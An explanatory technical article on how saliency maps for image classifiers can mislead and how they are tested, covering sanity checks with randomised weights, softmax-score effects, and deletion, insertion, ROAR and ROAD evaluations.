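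A bright region may also fail to explain why the classifier chose one class over another. Suppose a photograph of a Labrador adds to two class scores as follows:

| | "Labrador" | "Beagle" |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 3 | 3 |
| Head | 2 | 0 |
| Class score | 5 | 3 |

A map of either class score is brightest over the body, but the body adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect which is higher. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "Labrador" is about 88%. It stays at 88% when we hide the body and falls to 50% when we hide the head. A map based on the probability would therefore mark only the head, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the body had no effect on the "Labrador" score.

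The most distinctive part can also differ between photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that recognises some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. A single map that highlights a sail is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on sails to recognise ships in general.

### Several regions that would each be enough

An object can also look unimportant because the classifier can use something else in the picture instead, such as a dog's other eye. A simple example is a class score of max(*a*, *b*), the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* and *b* measure the evidence in two regions. If both are 1, removing either region alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

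The difficulty appears in practice too. Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanation methods on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They built each classifier to use at most ten words for any one review, so they could check how many of those words each method found. LIME found over 90% of them on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on a tree's prediction.

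Shapley values solve only part of the problem, because one number per region cannot show whether either region is enough on its own or both are necessary. Each region gets an importance of 0.5 when the score is max(*a*, *b*), and also when it is min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two values. The two maps are identical, although covering one region has no effect on the max and reduces the min to 0.

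Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such alternatives in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for small sets of squares that let the network, a VGG, keep at least 90% of its original confidence when the rest of the image was blacked out. Each set also had to be minimal, meaning that removing any square lowered the confidence below that threshold. To avoid trying every combination, their program started from the squares that an ordinary saliency map ranked highest, added squares one at a time and kept the most promising sets.

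For about 80% of the images, ten squares (about a fifth of the picture) or fewer were enough. The ten squares that Grad-CAM ranked highest were enough for only about half of the images. In a photograph of a goldfinch, the classifier confidently answered "goldfinch" from each of three quite different regions, although the usual maps suggested a much narrower explanation.

It is less clear how common such alternatives are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two non-overlapping regions per image, but their breakdown implies an average of only about 1.2, with one region for 79% of images, two for 15% and more than two for about 3%. This still suggests that nearly a fifth of the images had at least two separate regions that were each enough. The true share may be higher, because a wider search found more of them. However, a mostly black picture is very different from a photograph,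 so a region that is enough by itself may not be what the network uses when the whole picture is visible.

Shitole and colleagues designed Structured Attention Graphs to display the alternatives. A graph starts with up to three sufficient regions, then shows how the classifier's confidence changes as the program removes squares one at a time. A viewer can see, for example, that losing the square with the bird's eye matters in one region, while another region doesn't contain the eye.

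In one study, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and chose the one they thought would get higher confidence from the classifier. They answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly with the graphs, but only 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, another method that produces a single map. Those two scores are barely better than guessing. The test suits the graphs because they directly show the effect of covering squares, and participants could also click to highlight the relevant parts. In a second test without clicking, participants still did better with the graphs than with the ordinary maps. The graphs took longer to read.

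Alternative cues can also make explanations based on learned concepts misleading. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same research group, describes a concept that marked the red spot on the head of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on females, which lack the spot. The method had merged two cues that could each identify the species into one concept. Someone who saw only males would have named the concept "red spot", which would be wrong for females.

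### Similar predictions, different maps

Two models can perform equally well for different reasons. The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network were both good at recognising horses, but only one relied heavily on the source tag. Their maps differed, and the edited photographs suggested that each map correctly showed what its classifier relied on.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied this problem for models that predict human ratings instead of classes. Twenty-five people had rated 1,367 AI-generated images for authenticity, meaning how real each image looked. The researchers took six networks already trained on other images, left them unchanged, and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated this ten times per network, with different starting weights and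 different divisions of the images.

People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely correlated (0.84), so a model could predict authenticity fairly well by responding only to quality. To check for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson also calculated how well each model's predictions matched the authenticity ratings after removing the effect of quality.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing quality | Agreement of Grad-CAM maps between repetitions |
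|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality, yet their maps were among the most consistent. A consistent map of such a model would show what makes an image look well made, which a researcher could easily mistake for what makes it look real.

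Maps from different networks agreed much less than maps from repetitions of the same network. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were low to moderate. With a method that masks squares of three sizes, the correlations were close to zero on average, although the two VGG networks had a correlation of 0.35. LIME maps also agreed only weakly. Re Depaolini and Hasson call the explanations non-identifiable, because a model's success at predicting human judgements doesn't determine which parts of the image explain those judgements.

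The high agreement between repetitions is partly to be expected, since most of each network never changed. The low agreement between networks could mean that the networks used different evidence or that the maps were noisy. LIME's weighted sums fitted the models only moderately well, and the researchers didn't run randomisation tests on their maps, so noise can't be ruled out.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar predictions either. Two models that each have a correlation of about 0.63 with people's ratings can still disagree about many images. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation to 0.73, which could not have happened if they had all made the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement between maps may therefore reflect real differences between models.

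A map can still help explain the network it came from, but even if the classifier uses the highlighted object, it may not recognise that object as a person would. A network may agree with a person that an image is authentic, and its map may highlight a face, but another equally accurate network may give a different map. Even for ordinary object recognition, researchers disagree about which properties matter. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite Geirhos and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, and Burgert and colleagues, who disputed this in 2025.

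### When a map should miss the object

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the hospital scanner's mark in the earlier example, a faithful map of that classifier can do badly on a localisation test. A typical background can also be a shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that won a PASCAL VOC competition and recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails.

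In a simplified version, the water adds 4 to the "boat" score and the boat adds 1. One map gives 80% of its brightness to the water and 20% to the boat, and another reverses these shares. If we measure localisation by the share of brightness on the object, the second map scores four times as high. But it is wrong about the classifier, because hiding the water would lower the "boat" score by 4 and hiding the boat would lower it by only 1. The second map also obscures the most useful fact about this classifier, which is that it may fail on a boat standing on a trailer.

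High localisation is therefore evidence that a map is accurate only if we have separate evidence that the classifier uses the object. Otherwise, the map may be bright over the object because the method tends to highlight prominent things. We can detect such a method by comparing its maps for classifiers that rely on different cues. If it highlighted the horse for both the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network, even in photographs where the Fisher vector classifier depended on the source tag, it would pass a localisation test for both classifiers but be wrong about the Fisher vector classifier.

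## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can show whether the method highlights prominent objects regardless of the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with several popular methods. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

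### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. In the main version of the test, cascading randomisation, they began with the last layer, which produces the class scores, and worked back towards the pixels, making a new map after each step. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

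They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important. One kept the minus signs in the maps and the other ignored them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the fourth measure compares the directions of edges. All four are close to 0 when one map is pure noise.

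Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the learned weights were replaced with random ones, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, even when every weight was random. This fits the finding of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. One network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

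In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and three of the four similarity measures stayed high. But the rank correlation calculated with minus signs kept fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Suppose four pixels have the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, gradient times input gives 4, −3, 2 and −1. If the random network's gradients are −1, −1, 1 and 1, it gives −4, −3, 2 and 1. The absolute values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1 and a viewer could not use them to tell the two networks apart. The rank correlation of the signed maps is −0.2.

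### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A medical classifier trained this way would have learned nothing about disease, so if its maps looked the same as those of a properly trained classifier, the maps could not explain a diagnosis.

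| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

### Where the outlines come from

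An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. A bird usually has more sharp edges than the sky behind it, so the edge detector's output is bright over the bird. Someone who expects the network to recognise the bird by its beak will find a bright beak in it and may take that as confirmation.

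A plain gradient can trace edges even in a very simple network with an untrained filter. For example, the input might be a long row of pixels whose values change from 1 to 3 at one point. The network applies a filter with weights 2 and −1 to every pair of neighbours, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Away from the edge, the filter gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 or 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, so the ReLUs are on. For the pair that straddles the edge, it gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so that ReLU is off. A pixel away from the edge belongs to two active pairs, once with weight 2 and once with weight −1, so its gradient is 1. The two pixels at the edge each belong to only one active pair, so their gradients are −1 and 2. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for images and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

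Multiplying the gradient by the input also outlines a digit on a black background, whatever the network has learned, because the product is zero wherever the image is black. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially when most of the image was blank.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps for an Inception network looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high. They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether a sentence about a film is positive. BERT's explanations changed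 after the first step even with the multiplication, because BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and adding up the importances over that list cancels most of the pattern that comes from the input.

Whether the visible outline counts as a failure is debatable. If a map divides the class score among the pixels relative to a black baseline, black pixels should receive none of the score in any network. The outline is then correct, but it contains no information about what the network has learned.

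### Does the choice of pictures decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that maps of a trained network and a random network can look alike even if the method works well. An ordinary picture of a digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a map of the trained network should cover it, and a map of the random network might reasonably do so too. They think this objection may also apply to ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

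They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise whether a digit was complete. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and both were right 99% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

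They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify only the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The map for this network highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the same network before this training covered both photographs. The plain gradient worked about as well as guided backpropagation in these experiments.

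The results show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the weights, but they rest on example maps judged by eye, without the similarity measures of the 2018 study. They also don't make the maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If a map of a bird looks the same with trained and random weights, a viewer learns nothing from it about the training, whether the method or the photograph causes the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods, since both pass it when the task is suitable.

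Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three networks that draw a rectangle around each object and name it. The result depended more on the network than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation reduces to the ordinary gradient, and with random weights it gave a noisy map. As Faster R-CNN's weights were randomised, a checkerboard pattern appeared in its maps. This pattern kept the maps' SSIM high even though it shifted across the image.

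### Noise and strong activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two kinds of test ranked the methods differently. In the first, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than those three methods on the second test, which randomised the classifier's weights.

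Gradient maps may do well in the randomisation test partly because noise does well in it. A program that ignored the classifier and gave every pixel a random number would produce an unrelated map each time. The SSIM between maps would be close to zero, so the program would rank among the best methods. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the change in a gradient map may have nothing to do with the loss of the learned weights.

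Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If these layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong activations tend to remain important too. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and their new weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Ignoring signs, the weaker channel will contribute more only about 6% of the time.

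In a ResNet, some connections bypass the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful map should then hardly change, but under the test, such a small change would count against the map.

These arguments are weaker once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found no change in guided backpropagation maps even then. The blurring test also supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to, because blurring removes fine detail, so a map that merely traced edges might do well too. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, which does poorly in the randomisation test, though this doesn't affect their proofs.

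Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network changes. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods whose maps it does affect.

### Repaired tests, and what a result establishes

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it, and randomises the layers starting with those nearest the pixels. Averaging made gradient maps from trained and random networks look more alike but barely affected guided backpropagation, which supports the claim that noise had helped the gradient in the original test. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so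 this kind of noise explains only a small part of that difference.

Their "efficient" version measures a map's complexity before and after randomising the whole network. It sorts the map's values into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. If the original values fall equally into two bins and the new ones equally into four, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.39. The score is the relative rise, here 1. The positions of the pixels don't affect the entropy, so if randomisation only moved the bright pixels elsewhere, the score would be 0.

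The efficient test changed the ranking of the methods considerably and put guided backpropagation above the gradient. But it did not always put random maps last, since Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP scored slightly lower than they did in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. On this check, where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74, so the revision helped only a little.

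The maps from every saliency method in this study changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised, so every method passes if any change counts. Whether guided backpropagation passes therefore depends partly on how large a change the test requires.

When a method clearly fails this test, its maps for the networks and pictures tested are nearly the same whatever the network has learned. Such a map is not evidence that the network has learned a shortcut, even if it highlights one. The method may still work for another network or task, as the experiments with paired photographs suggest.

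A pass shows only that the weights influence the map in some way. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Random maps, for example, would pass because they change every time, but they contain no information about the network. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), methods that remove parts of the input reliably pass the weight test. This is unsurprising, because they calculate importance directly from the network's outputs. Researchers still use the test, but some have become more cautious about it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three layers of VGG-16 as a supplement to other checks and acknowledges its shortcomings.

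### Maps that change when the predictions do not

Some maps have the opposite problem and change even though the classifier's behaviour hasn't. Kindermans and colleagues found this with their two networks for differently encoded digits. They argue that a map should stay the same in such cases, a requirement they call input invariance. Guided backpropagation met this requirement, despite its failures in the other test, and so did the plain gradient. LRP and gradient times input did not.

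For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the difference between a white stroke and the baseline is 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so the map changes. A black baseline is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the difference is 1 in both and the map stays the same. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to the pixels instead of a single number, the map changed with the black baseline too.

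This problem seems to come from the choice of baseline rather than from the formula. Adding the checkerboard to both the baseline and the picture doesn't change the importances, because the formula uses only the difference between the two and the gradients along the path between them.

Evidence from small changes to the photograph is harder to dismiss. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that such changes can alter a map while the predicted class stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues studied the role of geometry in a 2019 paper. According to a summary by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, that paper found that barely visible changes can manipulate an explanation because the network's output has sharp bends.

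The gradient of max(*a*, *b*), the operation used in max-pooling, can jump when its inputs change slightly. For *a* = 1.00, raising *b* from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the score by only 0.01 but turns the gradient from (1, 0) into (0, 1). With a smooth substitute, ln(*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*), the gradient only moves from about (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), so the map hardly changes. Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that replacing ReLUs with smooth functions makes explanations more robust. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that smooth versions of ReLU and max-pooling also made explanations agree better with the network's output.

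Both gradients of max(*a*, *b*) are correct, because each describes the effect of tiny changes to its own picture. But a doctor who got very different maps for two scans that look identical would have little reason to trust either map as a general account of the classifier. The results also mean that whoever supplies a photograph may be able to influence what its map highlights.

### What the class scores have in common

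Someone who controls the network can change its maps without touching the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a simple mathematical reason. With *S* for the class scores and *p* for the probabilities, softmax is

*pᵢ* = exp(*Sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*Sⱼ*).

Adding the same function of the image, *g*(*x*), to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator of the softmax by exp(*g*(*x*)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of *g*. Since *g* can be almost any function, it can be chosen to make the gradient map show almost anything.

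For example, a classifier with two pixels might have the scores 3*a* and *a*, to which we add 10*b*:

| | Original | With 10*b* added |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first class | 3*a* | 3*a* + 10*b* |
| Score of the second class | *a* | *a* + 10*b* |
| Gradient of the first score | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Difference between the scores | 2*a* | 2*a* |
| Gradient of the difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

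If *a* is 1, both classifiers give the first class a probability of about 88%, whatever the value of *b*. The new gradient map marks *b* as by far the most important pixel, although *b* has no effect on the classification.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a convolutional network. Changing the network strongly distorted maps based on class scores but left maps based on probabilities the same. A shared function can also arise without tampering. In the earlier Labrador example, the body added 3 to the scores for both "Labrador" and "beagle". Classifiers are usually trained to improve their probabilities, and this training does not directly penalise such a shared part.

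The gradient of a class score correctly describes how that score responds to each pixel, so Srinivas and Fleuret overstate their case when they call individual class scores and their gradients "meaningless on their own". They also set out to explain why the maps of ordinary trained networks have a good deal of structure. They suggest that a class score partly reflects how typical a picture is of its class. When they trained networks to strengthen this relationship, the gradient maps became more structured, and when they weakened it, the maps became less structured. If they are right, a bright region in a map for "dog" may show what makes the picture a typical photograph of a dog, rather than what distinguishes the dog from a wolf.

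This weakens the case for using scores instead of probabilities, as Simonyan and colleagues did to exclude the effect of other classes. The classification depends on a comparison between classes, and the gradient of a probability includes it:

∇*pᵢ* = *pᵢ* × (∇*Sᵢ* − Σ *pⱼ* ∇*Sⱼ*).

The sum is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the probabilities. Subtracting it removes whatever the scores share. In the example with *a* = 1, the gradient of the first class's probability is about (0.21, 0) with or without the added 10*b*. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that networks that are equivalent only near a particular photograph can also have very different score maps there, even though their probability maps are the same.

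Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradients are close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain. If *a* is 5, the gradient in the example is about (0.0001, 0). The gradient of the difference between two scores stays at (2, 0), but someone has to choose which class to compare with.

The images that Simonyan and colleagues made of whole classes have the same weakness, because they also maximise a class score. If the input must have norm 1, the input with the highest score for the first class is (1, 0) in the original classifier and about (0.29, 0.96) after adding 10*b*. The image would then mostly show a pixel that doesn't affect the choice of class.

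Scores are still reasonable for finding what raises the "dog" score, but the difference between the "dog" and "wolf" scores is better for explaining why a classifier chose "dog" over "wolf".

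## How can a map be tested when the right answer is unknown?

A map that changes when the network's weights change may still highlight the wrong regions. Since there is no correct map to compare it with, most tests alter parts of the picture in the order the map ranks them and measure how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) described an early version of this test for colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by a map's values. Starting with the most relevant, they replaced 100 squares (about 16% of the picture) with random colours, one at a time, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. The score should fall quickly if the map is right.

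Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its usual name, deletion. They plot the class probability against the share of the picture removed and measure the area under the curve, so a lower number is better. Suppose two maps of the same photograph each give an order for removing it in three equal steps:

| | Whole picture | One third removed | Two thirds removed | All removed | Area |
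|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Second map | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |

Each step adds one third (its width) times the average of the values at its two ends. This gives (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.10)/3 = 0.40 for the first map and (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30)/3 = 0.67 for the second. The first map is better by this measure because its ranking places the influential regions earlier.

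The deletion area depends only on the order in which a map ranks the regions. A map that gives three regions the values 3, 2 and 1 has the same area as one that gives them 100, 2 and 1, so a low area doesn't support a claim that one region matters fifty times as much as another.

Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy because the classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

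Their paper also introduced RISE, a method for making maps. RISE covers a photograph with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. In the earlier example, the probability of "dog" was 0.9 with the dog's head and the grass both visible, 0.8 with only the head and 0.3 with only the grass. RISE would give the head (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the grass (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have had an advantage over Grad-CAM because both RISE and the tests hide parts of the picture.

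Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE was best on insertion, with 0.50 against 0.28 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but LRP was better on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they also restore useful secondary details. The paper prefers deletion because it begins with pictures close to the original photograph, while insertion begins far from it.

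### Missing evidence or a strange picture?

Photographs rarely contain patches of random colour. If the score falls when such a patch covers part of the image, the classifier may have lost evidence, or it may just respond badly to a kind of picture it wasn't trained on.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from about 77% to 0.5%. The researchers then trained new networks on pictures damaged in the same way, which reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network must have failed mainly because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

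This can make comparisons between maps unfair, because removing the pixels they highlight damages the picture in different ways. Removing the scattered pixels in a speckled gradient map covers the photograph with something like noise, while removing the region in a Grad-CAM map leaves one large hole and the rest intact. One altered picture may be less like the classifier's training images than the other, regardless of which map highlighted more of the evidence.

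The results also seem to depend on how similar the original photographs are to those the classifier was trained on. Samek and colleagues trained a classifier on the MIT Places collection and tested it with photographs from that collection and from another, SUN397. Removing squares in the order given by gradient maps worked better than a random order on MIT Places, at least at first, but worse than a random order on SUN397. They suggest that the gradients were less meaningful for SUN397 because the network had not learned to handle such images properly.

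### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new network on the damaged pictures so that they would no longer be unfamiliar to it. In their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), they make a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the result. The more accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to be.

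Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every level and on three collections of photographs. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, as they can in SmoothGrad. That can't fully explain the improvement, because squaring a single map without averaging helped only a little.

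ROAR's results don't show that gradient maps are worse than random numbers, because ROAR never tests the network that the maps explain. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it tests a series of new networks, and so measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, it is less certain that the removed pixels were uninformative to the original network, because the new one may have learned to use something that the original ignored.

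A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a map covers exactly the dog in every photograph of a dog, removal leaves a dog-shaped hole in each one, which the new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it may have been perfectly faithful.

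ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports as a persistent bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's, but caught up after smoothing. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A retrained network can reconstruct a dog's ear if every second pixel is removed, but not if the whole ear is removed, as happens with a smooth map. In an example from Hooker and colleagues, the two successful variants of SmoothGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The two variants may therefore owe part of their success to the shape of their maps.

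Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of their datasets, including some for a companion test that keeps the important pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. That was too much computation to do on ImageNet, so it used a dataset of very small images instead.

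### Replacements that are harder to notice

A solution that needs less computation is to keep the original network and fill in the missing pixels less conspicuously. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) uses the median colour of the training images instead of black. ROAD (Remove and Debias), introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. In a single row, two missing pixels between the values 2 and 8 would become 4 and 6, because 4 is the average of 2 and 6, and 6 is the average of 4 and 8.

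A filled hole is harder to detect, so its shape reveals less about the class. ROAD also needs no retraining, and Rong and colleagues report that it cuts computation by up to 99%. But filling a hole with an average of its surroundings looks natural only if the hole is small or the surroundings are plain. A large hole becomes a smear, which is also unusual in a photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

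Inpainting uses a generative network to fill the hole with something plausible. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used it to make maps rather than score them, changing LIME so that an inpainting network called LaMa replaces the hidden superpixels. Scoring by deletion would face the same difficulties. To check realism, they measured the distance between the activations that 50,000 altered pictures and 10,000 real photographs produced inside a classifier.

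| Replacement | Distance from real photographs | Agreement between repeated explanations | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the superpixel | 30.5 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill, an older inpainting network | 56.5 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

LaMa's pictures were much closer to real photographs, but DeepFill's were further away than plain patches of colour. Inpainting is therefore not automatically more realistic. Both networks also made the explanations slower and less repeatable. (The last two columns are for versions that enlarge each hole by five pixels.)

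They enlarged the holes because LaMa could otherwise restore the object that had been removed. In a photograph of three rose hips, the superpixels left a thin rim of the fruit visible, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. Enlarging the hole hid the rim, so LaMa filled the hole with background.

Enlarging the hole wouldn't help when the evidence extends over much of the picture. One example is the classifier that calls a husky a wolf when there is snow. If we delete a patch of snow, an inpainting network will probably replace it with more snow. The "wolf" score would hardly change, and we might conclude that snow is unimportant. A grey patch would work better here, despite looking unnatural. Realistic replacement tests whether the patch matters given its surroundings, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

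### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build a problem with a known answer, as Hooker and colleagues did to defend retraining. Each of their artificial examples had 16 numbers. Only the first four contained information about the label, and all 16 shared a random disturbance. They then removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a simple linear model soon fell, as it would if the removed numbers had been informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

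They conclude that testing without retraining can reward a completely wrong ranking. But the ranking may not have been wrong about the model, as a smaller example shows. Suppose the label is the sign of a signal *s*, *n* is a disturbance, and the model receives three numbers: *s* + *n*, 2*s* + *n*, and *n* alone. The third number contains no information about the label, but the model can subtract it from the second to get exactly 2*s*. If *s* is 1 and *n* is −5, the model computes −3 − (−5) = 2 and correctly answers "positive". With the third number set to zero, it gets −3 and answers "negative", so it did rely on that number. A new model trained without the third number can still find the label by subtracting the first number from the second, which gives *s*.

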